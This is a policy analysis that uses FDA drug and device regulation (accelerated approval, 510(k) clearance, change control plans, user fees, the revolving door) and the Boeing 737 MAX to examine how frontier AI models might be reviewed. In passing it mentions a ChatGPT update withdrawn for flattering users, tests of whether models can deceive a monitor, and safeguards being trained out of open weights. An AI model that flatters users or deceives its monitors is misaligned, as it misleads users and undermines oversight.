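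It is less clear that the law has made withdrawals quicker. Liu and colleagues found that the time from approval to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years for drugs approved in 2013 to 3.6 years for those approved in 2017. Most of that period came before the law, and part of the fall is an artefact, because a drug approved in 2017 could not have taken 9.9 years to be withdrawn by the time the study appeared in 2024.

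The FDA approved Zepzelca in June 2020 for previously treated small cell lung cancer because it shrank tumours. On 12 June 2026 its maker, Jazz Pharmaceuticals, announced that patients in the confirmatory trial had lived a median of 8.7 months on Zepzelca and 10.7 months on ordinary chemotherapy. The FDA withdrew the approval for that use on 30 September, as Attobrah (2026) reported in *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*. That was 110 days after the announcement, compared with more than three years for Makena. But Jazz had agreed to the withdrawal, so the case didn't test the new powers. Doctors had also been prescribing the drug for six years by then.

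Officials can also choose not to use their powers. Elevidys, a gene therapy for the same disease as eteplirsen, received accelerated approval in June 2023. The confirmatory trial missed its main goal, yet in June 2024 the FDA gave Elevidys full approval for some patients and extended its use to those who could no longer walk. Anbil (2026) reports in *Here's How FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway Has Evolved Since '24* that three review teams and two senior officials had objected. After two patients who could not walk died of liver failure in 2025, the FDA restricted the treatment to patients who can walk.

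*The scale of prolonged uncertainty* (2026) reports that overdue trials were still common in January 2026 and that some of the drugs concerned could be prescribed to tens of thousands of patients. The problem extends beyond accelerated approval. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, gives the example of Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases. The FDA approved it in 2021 on condition that its maker run a further safety study, but by late 2025 the study had enrolled 21 of its planned 300 patients. The study was meant to examine liver damage, among other things, and the FDA had meanwhile identified dozens of cases possibly or probably linked to the drug. Hilzenrath also analysed FDA data and found hundreds of follow-up studies behind schedule.

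More encouragingly, companies completed their follow-up studies for nearly nine in ten drugs approved with that requirement, according to RAPS's *Study*. This and the earlier finding can both be true if most studies finish eventually but many finish late.

### Releasing a model on early tests

Suppose a regulator has 30 days to review a model and wants to know whether it helps novices make a virus. A written test takes a day, while a laboratory experiment takes eight weeks. The regulator could allow release based on the written test, provided that the developer finishes the experiment within four months and restricts the model's answers on biology if the experiment shows that it helps novices. This would be accelerated approval for AI, even if the regulator called it a faster review.

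The analogy is limited because a drug's confirmatory trial looks for a benefit, while a safety study of an AI model would mostly look for rare harms. A few hundred patients may be enough to find a benefit, but failing to find a rare harm proves much less. If reviewers read 30,000 randomly chosen conversations and find no serious misuse, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 10,000 (three divided by the sample size). At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a week could have 10,000 harmful ones. To find rare harms, a developer would need to monitor all traffic automatically and have people investigate whatever is flagged.

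The United States would also need a new law before any agency could attach such conditions to a release. An overdue study would hardly justify an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act.

### Hosted models and published weights

Follow-up duties are only useful if someone can act on the results. When a model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can restrict it, return to an earlier version or switch it off within hours. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to one of its ChatGPT models within a week because it had made the model excessively flattering. The removal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed that a government can also force a withdrawal. Switching a model off stops it from doing further harm, but doesn't undo the effects of flawed software it has written or dangerous instructions it has given.

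Nobody can recall a model's published weights. A regulator could order the developer and the large download sites to take them down, but people who already had copies could keep running them, sharing them and training the safeguards out of them. Those copies don't run out, whereas a withdrawn drug disappears as pharmacies return their stock and patients finish their pills.

Publishing a model's weights also makes the follow-up study harder. The developer can see how people use the model when it hosts it, but not when they run it on their own machines.

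A regulator could therefore allow a new model to run as a hosted service after the shorter review, and let the developer publish the weights only after the follow-up study. Publication would then require the stronger evidence that is supposed to be needed for conversion to full approval. This would delay open models by months, which would hurt researchers and small companies that depend on them. The delay would be easier to justify for a model that far surpassed existing open models than for one that only matched them.

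### What would count as a confirmatory study

The follow-up study should measure the outcome that the early test stood in for. If the early test was a written virology exam, the study could be a laboratory experiment like Active Site's. That experiment suggests that the follow-up can be more reassuring than the written test. A developer that expected a reassuring result would have a reason to finish the study early, because it could then lift its restrictions.

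For hacking, the developer could compare its predictions before release with the attacks that it and outside security teams later traced to the model. For everyday harms, such as insecure code, it could give a new version to a random half of its users and compare the results. Software companies already test new features this way.

As with tests named before training, the developer and the regulator should agree in advance on the measure, the deadline and the result that would trigger restrictions, to avoid a late change like the one in the Aduhelm case. They should also agree on which later changes to the model would require a new study. Liu and colleagues found that 30 of 48 conversions were for a different use from the original one, often because the company had run its confirmatory trial in different patients. An AI developer could similarly finish studying one version of a model after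 users had moved to a newer one.

The developer would have an even stronger incentive to delay than a drug company, because it could replace the model before the study was due and start again with a new one. To prevent this, the regulator could refuse to give the next model a faster review until the developer had reported on the last. It could also make permission expire on a fixed date unless the developer had filed its results. Under that rule, a company that delayed would lose its sales, whereas the FDA had to spend years proving that Makena should be withdrawn.

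### When users depend on a model

Withdrawal gets harder as more people come to rely on a product. Makena's maker, for example, could cite women who had no alternative. Attobrah found that when the FDA withdrew Zepzelca's older use, public statements didn't specify what patients already taking it should do.

Users can grow attached to an AI model quickly. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. So many users complained, despite being offered the newer model, that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. A regulator that withdrew a company's best model would face objections from businesses that had built products on it, and perhaps from hospitals or utilities for which a sudden shutdown would be dangerous. The regulator might hesitate even with good evidence, so the follow-up study should be due within months, before many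 customers have reorganised their work around the model.

Partial restrictions are easier to impose than complete withdrawal. Zepzelca is still sold as a maintenance treatment in combination with another drug, and Elevidys is still sold for patients who can walk. An AI regulator could require a developer to block one kind of request or limit a dangerous ability to vetted customers. It could also require the developer to keep its previous model running until the follow-up study was complete, so that customers could go back to it.

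## Medical devices and software cleared by fast routes

Medical devices resemble AI models more than drugs do. Device makers keep revising their products, usually base new ones on old ones, and now often put AI inside them, whereas a drug's active ingredient stays the same for as long as the drug is on sale. The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). But most of these devices do one narrow job, such as flagging a possible tumour on a scan. As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any that used generative AI, which writes text or produces images.

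### How small changes add up

Under the 510(k) route, a maker cites an existing device, called the "predicate". The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, and any differences in technology must not raise different questions about safety and effectiveness. Makers often rely on laboratory bench tests to show this.

The maker of a hypothetical insulin pump tests the first version in patients. The second version adds a wireless remote, and the maker shows on a bench that it sends the right commands. The third version adds software that recommends doses. The maker compares this version with the second and checks the recommended doses against old patient records. Each change looks small, but nobody has tested the complete third version in a patient. So nobody has noticed that when the wireless signal drops, the software fails to register the last dose and recommends it again.

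Small losses in performance can add up too. If each version is allowed to be three percentage points less accurate than the one before, the fourth could be nine points less accurate than the first and still have passed every comparison.

Real chains can be much longer. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traces the family tree of the netting that surgeons use to repair hernias and other weak tissue. Eleven meshes each had more than 100 descendants, and the FDA's public records contained no clinical data for any of them. Two were on sale before the current system began in 1976, six had no summary on file, and the other three had summaries that mentioned bench tests without giving the results.

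AI-enabled devices have similar histories. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023) examined those cleared from 2019 through 2021. More than a third could be traced back to a device without AI through the chain of earlier devices used to support their clearance. In radiology, the AI's task often changed along that chain.

An AI developer might release a model, train it further a month later to improve its programming skills, and then let it operate a computer unattended. A regulator that compared each version only with the previous one could clear all three versions without testing what the third can do with its new skills and access combined. A general-purpose model also has no single intended use on which to base the comparison. And a model can behave quite differently after a modest update, as OpenAI found when it had to withdraw an excessively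 flattering version of ChatGPT. Clearance by similarity would therefore probably work worse for frontier models than for medical devices. A regulator that still used it could compare each release with the last version it had examined in full, and require a new full review after a fixed period.

### Recalls under clearance and full approval

*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) found that cleared devices were less risky than those that went through premarket approval, the stricter route. Most researchers had expected cleared devices to be riskier. The study covered every device that came to market by either route from 2008 through 2017 and followed each one to the end of 2019.

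| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Share with any recall | 10.7 percent | 27.1 percent |
| Share with a Class I recall | 0.8 percent | 5.2 percent |
| Estimated chance of a recall within nine years | 12.6 percent | 32.0 percent |

Class I is the most serious recall category, for devices with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. Allowing for time on the market, approved devices had 2.7 times the risk of any recall and 7.3 times the risk of a Class I recall, compared with cleared devices.

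Approved devices are recalled at a higher rate than cleared ones largely because full approval is for riskier products, such as implanted pacemakers, while products such as powered wheelchairs go through clearance. Approved devices also more often have follow-up studies that can reveal faults. Some earlier research suggested the opposite because it counted recalls without adjusting for the far greater number of cleared devices. Dubin and colleagues suspect that other studies made approved devices look safer by counting each modification of an approved device as a new device.

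The comparison between routes is therefore weak evidence on whether clearance by similarity is safe. Comparing cleared devices with one another is more useful.

Everhart and colleagues (2023), in *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, used software to extract the predicates from public documents on 35,176 devices cleared from 2003 through 2018. Companies later recalled 11.4 percent of them. The chance of recall was 9.3 percentage points higher for devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls (margin of error 2.8 to 15.8), though fewer than one device in 100 was in that group. Devices that cited more predicates had slightly more recalls, and devices whose newest predicate was older had slightly fewer, presumably because there had been more time for the older predicates' faults to be found. An AI developer that releases a model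 every few months would be building on predecessors whose faults had had very little time to be found.

Kadakia and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, started with 156 cleared devices that had Class I recalls from 2017 through 2021. They could identify predicates for 127, and 56 of those (44 percent) had relied on a predicate with a Class I recall of its own, which the rules allow. Devices based on such predicates had 6.4 times the Class I recall risk of matched devices (margin of error 3.6 to 11.4). The most obvious explanation is that they inherited faults from their predicates. Another possibility is that some kinds of device are harder to make safe and the matching did not remove that difference.

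Both studies suggest a simple precaution for AI. If users have found a way past one model's safeguards, the regulator could try the same method on the next model before relying on its review of the earlier one.

Among fully approved devices, too, those modified more often tend to be recalled more often. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* reports that each additional modification a year was associated with a 28 percent higher risk of recall. Some of these modifications may have introduced faults, but makers may also modify devices more often when they already have problems.

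### What a recall does and does not show

A recall can involve taking a product back, repairing it or correcting its label. Manufacturers start most recalls themselves, so a careful company may have more recalls than a careless one. Heavy use also reveals faults sooner, as it does with drugs.

Some failures never lead to a recall. *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI, points out that a gradual loss of accuracy is not a reportable event, so the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture it. For example, software that reads scans could slowly become less accurate as hospitals replace their scanners, without any single error standing out.

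Recall counts would be even less reliable for AI models, because a developer can change a hosted model without telling anyone. To measure how often fast-lane models needed correcting, a regulator would have to require developers to keep a dated log of safety fixes.

### The Breakthrough Devices Program

This voluntary programme gives device makers early contact with the FDA and priority when they apply to sell their products. To enter, a device must treat or diagnose a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating condition more effectively. It must also use breakthrough technology, have no alternative on the market, be better than the alternatives, or otherwise be in patients' best interest.

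A maker can request the breakthrough designation at any time before its marketing application, and the FDA aims to answer within 60 days. But according to Morgan Lewis' *Breakthrough Devices Around the World* (2026), the FDA expects the device to be past the concept stage, so the request comes later in development than a filing before an AI training run. Makers that receive the designation can hold short, focused discussions with FDA staff and agree on the design of a clinical trial in advance.

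By 30 June 2026, the FDA had granted 1,320 designations and 210 marketing authorisations, according to FDA's *Breakthrough Devices Program*. About 16 percent of designations had therefore led to authorisation, though some of the other devices are presumably still in development.

The law firm Morgan Lewis warns clients that closer FDA involvement can lead to stricter evidence requirements and more complex trials. This may be good for patients, but it reduces the reward for disclosing early. An AI developer might likewise worry that an early filing would give officials more time to think of tests. Faster review would have to be worth the extra tests to the developer.

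The evidence behind breakthrough devices varies in quality. Walter Johnson reports in Stanford Law School's *The Growing Use of the FDA Breakthrough Devices Program and Recalls* (2026) that more than half of those authorised in 2024 came through the 510(k) route, which often requires no clinical trial. Devices cleared this way must be substantially equivalent to an existing one, which seems odd for a breakthrough. They might qualify on grounds other than new technology, but the FDA rarely reports which criterion a device met. The agency did not publish a list of authorised breakthrough devices until 2022, after journalists questioned its secrecy.

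By mid-2025, 17 of the 160 authorised breakthrough devices had been recalled, one of them in a Class I recall. That share is close to the 10.7 percent that Dubin and colleagues found for cleared devices, but the figures are hard to compare. Authorisations have been increasing, so many of the breakthrough devices had been on sale for only a short time, and some had full approval, which is associated with more recalls. Johnson also cites a 2020 study in which high-risk devices with priority review generally had earlier and more frequent recalls than those with standard review. Products that get priority tend to be more novel, so this doesn't show that faster review caused the problems.

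Johnson worries most about who pays when a device injures a patient. Federal law shields makers of fully approved devices from many injury claims under state law, apparently even if the review was expedited. Patients then bear more of the risk of a quick decision. An AI law that combined faster review with immunity from lawsuits would have the same effect, and would give developers less reason to keep testing after the review ended.

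The programme has begun to include products closer to frontier models. The Congressional Research Service reports that in March 2026 the FDA gave breakthrough designation to a generative AI application from RecovryAI that communicates directly with patients.

### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices to recall records in November 2024. Sixty of them (6.3 percent) accounted for 182 recalls. The most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error. Forty-three percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the share for cleared devices in general.

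Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (margin of error 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for the type of company, the medical specialty and the period of clearance. Validation could mean a trial in new patients or a test on existing patient data. Publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the devices but accounted for 92 percent of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch quickly. Public companies may also sell more units, which would reveal more faults.

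A newer study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), gives weaker support for the link between missing clinical evidence and recalls. It covered 903 devices authorised through August 2024, so its sample must overlap heavily with the earlier study's. Companies had recalled 7.8 percent of the devices with no clinical performance study and 2.6 percent of those with one. The gap shrank once the analysis allowed for other features. For a typical device with no reported problems, the estimated chance of recall within a year was 4.9 percent without a clinical study and 3.7 percent with one, and the margins of error overlapped almost completely.

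Hardware made a much clearer difference. Recalls affected 12.1 percent of devices that combined software with equipment, compared with 2.1 percent of standalone software. Many of these recalls may have had little to do with AI. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* attributes three-quarters of 113 recalls to software problems, but its examples include lost scans and slow equipment, which ordinary software can also cause.

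The studies make it plausible that testing on patients catches faults that bench tests miss, but they don't establish how many. None of them covers generative models. For frontier models, the timing of the recalls may be the more useful finding, because it suggests regulators should monitor most closely in the first months.

### Why an earlier clearance did not earn an exemption

In April 2026 the FDA refused a petition, backed by the radiology software maker Harrison.ai, to let a company with one cleared product launch similar ones without review. In exchange, the company would have monitored them after launch, according to the American College of Radiology (ACR). The proposal resembled the trade of faster review for early disclosure, except that the company would do its part after launch.

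The FDA replied that one clearance doesn't show that a company is good at developing such devices or that it will follow the same process next time. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency's evidence came from its own files. In one product category over several years, reviewers had put a hold on every application they eventually cleared. The reasons always included deficiencies in the performance tests or their results, and many of the makers already had a similar product on the market.

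A hold means reviewers need more from the company, so it doesn't prove the device was dangerous. But the holds show that reviewers regularly found gaps in the work of experienced makers. The FDA had reached a similar conclusion about companies' reputations in its Pre-Certification pilot.

The petition also argued that radiologists would easily notice errors. The FDA disagreed, because a doctor reading a mammogram often cannot tell whether the software is right without a biopsy. Users of AI models have the same difficulty. For example, people who ask a model for code they couldn't write themselves often can't tell whether it has a security flaw.

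### Changes disclosed in advance

The FDA suggested that makers instead use a predetermined change control plan, in which a company describes future changes when it applies to sell a device. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes without a new application. Congress authorised such plans in 2022. This is probably the existing programme closest to an exchange of early disclosure for speed.

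The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks the company to list the specific changes it intends to make, explain how it will carry out and test each one (including the results the new version must achieve), and assess the benefits and risks. The FDA recommends including only a limited number of changes, all specific enough to test.

A company that departs from its plan will usually need a new application, and selling the altered device without one can lead to seizure or a court order. If the FDA is unhappy with a plan, the company can withdraw it and still get the device authorised. The guidance also limits the problem of long chains: a maker whose predicate device has a plan must compare its own device with the version the FDA reviewed, not a version since changed under the plan.

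These rules avoid two weaknesses of the proposed AI bargain. The FDA can reject a vague plan before the company gains anything from it, and the company gets the benefit only while it follows the plan. But the company already has a working, tested device when it files. The reward is also larger than a faster review, since the agency doesn't examine the changed version before it reaches patients.

Few makers have taken up the offer. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found plans for 43 of 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 through 2025, or 5.4 percent. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that they called this a missed opportunity and could not identify what was holding companies back. Perhaps many companies don't know far enough ahead what they will want to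 change.

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a much higher count, reporting predetermined change control plans for 28 of 168 devices in 2024 alone. Poor records may explain some of the difference. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found that the FDA's database and the device summaries did not match for 9 of 34 radiology devices with plans. None of the public summaries described continuous performance monitoring or a threshold that would trigger retraining.

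No study appears to have compared the safety of devices changed under a plan with that of devices whose changes the FDA reviewed. The best available evidence is a single case, Fibresolve, which is software that helps doctors diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs from scans. Its maker, IMVARIA, developed a second version under a plan. The new version also uses each patient's age, sex and lung capacity.

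*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on the same 300 patients. The new version correctly identified 37 of the 83 patients who had the disease and correctly ruled it out in 191 of the other 217, compared with 34 and 188 for the old version. These differences could easily be due to chance, but the plan required only that the new version be no more than ten percentage points worse and still meet the minimum scores set for the original.

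The test suggests that the change did no obvious harm, but it has clear limits. The team included IMVARIA employees, and the patients' records dated from 2005 to 2018. Reusing patients makes the comparison fair, but it can't show how the new version would perform in a hospital with newer scanners. If IMVARIA kept choosing updates by their scores on these 300 patients, later versions could get better at this test without getting better at diagnosis.

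An AI developer could use a similar plan for routine updates to a model that had already passed review. The plan might allow monthly retraining to reduce programming mistakes, as long as scores on tests of hacking and dangerous biology stayed below agreed limits. But it would detect only the changes it measured, so a plan with just those two tests would have let through an update that made the model flatter its users. It would also be a poor fit for a new main training run, because the developer cannot specify beforehand what will change.

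## How fast lanes can bend a regulator towards industry

A regulator that reads a company's plans, comments on its tests and then judges the finished product may work with that company for a year or more. Officials can learn a lot in that time, but the long contact may also lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator's decisions gradually come to favour the firms it oversees over the public.

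Critics often allege capture on thin evidence. A decision that pleases a company isn't enough to show capture, because it may also be the right decision. Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist behind the studies of FDA deadlines, and the historian David Moss argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013) that anyone alleging capture should explain what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interests, and show that the industry worked to bring this about. Few studies meet this standard. The table lists four ways capture could happen and the evidence that would reveal each.

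| Route | How it could bend decisions | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The agency depends on fees from the companies it reviews. | Decisions favour companies more as their share of the funding rises. |
| Careers | Reviewers hope to work for those companies later. | Reviewers who left for industry had been more lenient than colleagues with similar products. |
| Information | The regulator knows only what companies tell it. | Its conclusions change when it gets evidence from someone else. |
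| Relationship | Officials who helped to shape a product want it to succeed. | They judge it more favourably than officials who are new to it. |

Early disclosure of training plans could make a regulator more dependent on companies' information and closer to their staff, though it would have little effect on fees or careers. Suppose reviewers read a developer's plan in January and suggest a different hacking test. The developer agrees, and in July its model passes. If an outside researcher then shows that the test was too easy, the reviewers have to admit their own mistake. They have also spent six months hearing about the model's risks in the developer's terms.

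The same filings could make the regulator more independent. If three developers file plans and two intend to test whether their models can deceive a monitor, the regulator can ask the third why it won't, months before anyone has announced a launch. It can only make such comparisons if several companies file, and it still needs its own tests to check what they tell it.

### Who pays for drug reviews

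Company fees covered 7 percent of the cost of the FDA's prescription drug reviews in fiscal year 1993 and 75 percent in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024). By 2025 the share was 77 percent, or $1.36 billion of $1.76 billion, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress*. Fees make up 49 percent of the whole agency's budget, a smaller share because taxpayers fund nearly all of its work on food, according to an FDA overview (2026).

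Annual funding for the FDA's human drugs programme rose by about $500 million between 2021 and 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026). Fees accounted for all of the increase, while the taxpayers' contribution fell slightly.

A company pays its fee when it applies, whatever the outcome, and the FDA pools the money, so the fee can't buy a favourable decision. The law also sets a minimum for public spending on drug reviews, but in 2025 that minimum was $288 million, less than a fifth of the total. If the fees influence the agency, they probably affect how it runs the whole programme rather than how it treats any one drug.

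Industry has its clearest opportunity to influence the FDA every five years, when the two negotiate the agency's performance goals, including its review deadlines. Congress has generally accepted the results unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service. The latest round, for 2028 to 2032, took 127 sessions (Orelli 2026, in *BIO 2026*). Minutes the FDA published show that industry representatives proposed changes to the agency's draft wording.

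Patient and consumer groups met the FDA separately. At their seventh meeting, scheduled for half an hour on 20 May, officials told them that the negotiations with industry had ended (FDA, 2026). The groups asked whether the agency would publish its recommended changes to the law as well as the agreement, and it said it would consider this. The agreement was open for public comment until 16 October and is due in Congress by 15 January 2027, according to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026).

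Companies have bargaining power in these talks. The FDA had proposed a $10 million penalty for companies that run their first human trials abroad. By April, the industry appeared to have replaced it with a $2 million discount for running them in the United States, according to BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026). The dispute was about where companies do research, so it shows that they can change the terms, but not that they have weakened safety standards.

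Research on the fees themselves is mixed. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) reviews 15 studies of how factors other than trial results affect approvals. In one, Carpenter and colleagues (2003) estimated that every 100 extra staff cut approval times by 3.3 months, and concluded that the number of reviewers mattered more than who paid them. In another, the economist Mary Olson (2004) found that fees had cut average review times by 34 percent even after allowing for the extra resources, which suggests that the agency had also become keener to avoid delay.

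Olson also found that large, research-intensive companies tended to get faster reviews before the fees, and that company characteristics mattered less afterwards. The fees may have made the FDA more responsive to the industry as a whole while reducing favouritism within it.

CAISI doesn't charge developers for its tests. If an AI regulator did rely on fees, it could depend much more on each company than the FDA does. The United States has only about five frontier developers, so one of them could supply a fifth of the regulator's budget.

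### Where reviewers work next

In 2016 Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad, doctors at Oregon Health & Science University, published a study of 55 people who had reviewed cancer and blood drugs at the FDA between 2001 and 2010. Of the 26 who left, 15 later worked or consulted for drug companies, according to KFF Health News' *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma*. Time's *Is the FDA Too Cozy With Drug Companies?* reported that Bien and Prasad could not find out what the others did next. The true number may therefore be higher.

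Prasad told Time that he did not suspect open collusion but worried that the prospect of such a job could make a reviewer "less likely to put your foot down". The study counted job moves but did not examine reviewers' decisions, so it could not test that worry.

*The FDA Revolving Door*, a doctoral dissertation (Yang, 2023), linked the careers of 724 reviewers to 1,121 drug applications from 2009 to 2019. About one in five reviewers later joined a company that had submitted an application during those years. They were no more likely than their colleagues to approve a drug at the first attempt. But drugs approved by supervisors who later left for industry had more reports of harm once on sale, which Yang interprets as a sign of leniency. Junior reviewers who later left spent longer on each application, perhaps to impress future employers.

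The result for supervisors is the closest thing here to direct evidence of capture through careers, but it is still indirect, because reports of harm also depend on how many people take a drug and how ill they are. Yang also found that companies that hired people with more reviewing experience later produced drugs with fewer reported harms, so a complete ban on such hiring could keep useful knowledge from the companies that need it.

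Outside advisers have similar incentives. Of 107 physicians who had advised the FDA on drug approvals, 66 later received payments from drug companies, according to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*.

Senior officials' moves to industry attract the most criticism. Patrizia Cavazzoni left as head of the FDA's drug centre in January 2025 and became Pfizer's chief medical officer a month later, according to BioSpace's *FDA Job Cuts, Key Departures Bring ‘Revolving Door’ Debate Front and Center*. When Peter Marks, the former head of the biologics centre, joined Eli Lilly that autumn, a regulatory consultant quoted in BioSpace's *FDA’s Lost Leaders* asked where else he was supposed to use his education and experience.

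The FDA may not be the most affected health agency. Kanter and Carpenter (2023), in *The Revolving Door In Health Care Regulation*, found that 32 percent of people appointed to the US health department between 2004 and 2020 left for industry. The largest net losses were at the public health agency and the agency that runs Medicare.

### How Boeing certified much of its own aircraft

According to Khan, Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that the United States test AI models under a system like that of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with power to block models that fail. The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work. The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of a regulator depending on a company for both information and judgement.

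Two of the new airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty reading from a single sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly.

According to a 2020 timeline by the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA eventually delegated 79 of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing. Early in the process, Boeing described MCAS as a system with limited power that would act only in unusual conditions. In 2016 Boeing changed the software so that MCAS could also act at low speed and move the tail much further, but did not send the FAA certification documents explaining the change. FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials deciding how much training pilots would need said they did not.

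The House transportation committee's final report, also from 2020, found that some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA had known about a simulator test in which a company pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation. The pilot judged that the result would be catastrophic, but nobody told the FAA. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of respondents who represented the FAA said they had felt undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own engineers on other safety questions.

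Delegation can't be the whole explanation, because it had been routine for decades while flying became much safer. Boeing was also in a hurry to compete with Airbus and wanted to spare airlines the cost of extra pilot training. But Boeing could decide which changes to emphasise, and the people responsible for telling the FAA about them depended on the company for their pay and promotion. Congress responded in December 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve the people who act on its behalf and making it an offence for managers to interfere with them.

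Boeing had disclosed MCAS early, but officials went on relying on a description that no longer matched the software. This is the most troubling part of the case for the AI bargain, because a training plan filed in January could mislead a regulator in the same way by July. A developer should therefore lose its faster review if it fails to report an important change.

### When advice becomes partnership

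The best-known case of officials getting too close to a company is the FDA's approval of Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug that the agency's advisers had voted against. Forrest and colleagues recount that a congressional inquiry found the FDA had collaborated inappropriately with the drug's maker, Biogen. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* describes a plan, seemingly devised by officials and company representatives together, to win approval on the basis of reduced plaques.

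Concern for a company's survival can also influence a regulator's decision. The head of the FDA's drug centre, who overruled her reviewers to approve eteplirsen in 2016, had cited a concern that rejection might threaten the maker's finances. She may have been thinking of patients, who would have had no hope of getting the drug if the company had failed. A young AI developer that needed a launch to stay in business could make the same argument to its regulator.

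These are notorious cases, and they don't show that early advice usually biases decisions. Chandra and colleagues detected no difference in safety when the FDA advised companies intensively under its breakthrough programme. An agency could measure the effect of the relationship itself by having officials who had never met the company independently judge some of the same applications. None of the studies described here did this.

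### Why an agency may resist

Carpenter gives a different account of the FDA in *Reputation and Power* (2010). He argues that the agency protects its standing with scientists, politicians and the public because its authority depends on their respect. Approving a drug that harms people is a visible and lasting mistake, so the agency has a strong reason to refuse even a powerful company.

The same concern can explain why an agency hurries, because delay also damages its reputation, at least when patients are well organised. Carpenter found in a 2002 study, which Forrest and colleagues include in their review, that the FDA approved drugs faster when the disease had wealthier patient groups and more media coverage. A quick approval may therefore be a response to patients, even if the company benefits just as much.

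Forrest and colleagues conclude that undue influence is hard to distinguish from legitimate judgement because the FDA has no explicit criteria for weighing the factors it considers. Ten of the 15 studies they reviewed mainly measured how fast the agency approved drugs, which reveals little about whether the approvals were right. The most consistent finding was that FDA decisions closely match the recommendations of its advisory committees. This is reassuring, though somewhat less so given the later payments to advisers. Carpenter or Olson led eight of the studies, so the field relies heavily on two researchers.

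Suppose an AI regulator and a developer agree to replace an eight-week experiment with a two-day test. The change could be a sign of regulatory capture, or the short test could be better. Outsiders could tell which only if someone ran both on several models and published how often the short test missed a danger that the long one found.

Concern for reputation may restrain an AI regulator less than it restrains the FDA. CAISI is young, few voters have heard of it and it can't block a release, so the public might not blame it for a dangerous model. Its reputation would be at greater risk if it published a judgement on every model it tested.

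### Hiring from the laboratories and writing tests with them

Most people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. The US AI Safety Institute named Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, as its head of AI safety in 2024. Under OpenAI's June 2026 proposal, Congress would let CAISI hire quickly, pay competitively and bring in experienced researchers temporarily. Khan thinks a revolving door is almost unavoidable here, but points out that the proposal includes no rules on recusal, conflicts of interest or cooling-off periods.

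A temporary evaluator who has worked at a company may know where it is likely to have cut corners, but may also share its assumptions about which risks are serious or expect to return there in two years. *Rethinking revolving door research* notes that, in government generally, people who arrive from industry can bring its outlook with them.

The design of the tests may matter even more than who runs them. OpenAI proposes that CAISI work with developers and others to measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. CAISI would write the methods but rely partly on measurements from the companies. Khan argues that whoever defines the benchmark decides what counts as dangerous, and that "a neutral statute sitting on industry-authored benchmarks is, in effect, an industry regime".

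Suppose, for example, that CAISI measures the share of a laboratory's research tasks that AI completes without help. To use invented figures, the score might be 60 percent if CAISI counts only tasks that take a person less than an hour, and 30 percent if it also counts tasks that take several days. Companies could argue honestly for either choice. If a score above 50 percent triggered extra safeguards, they would have a strong reason to prefer including the longer tasks. Officials who had never worked in a laboratory might not notice how the choice affected the score.

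For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about industry influence more broadly. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (influencing what policymakers discuss), 13 mentioned direct advocacy, and nine mentioned information management. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to weak rules or none. These are informed opinions, and the study did not measure whether industry influence had changed any decision.

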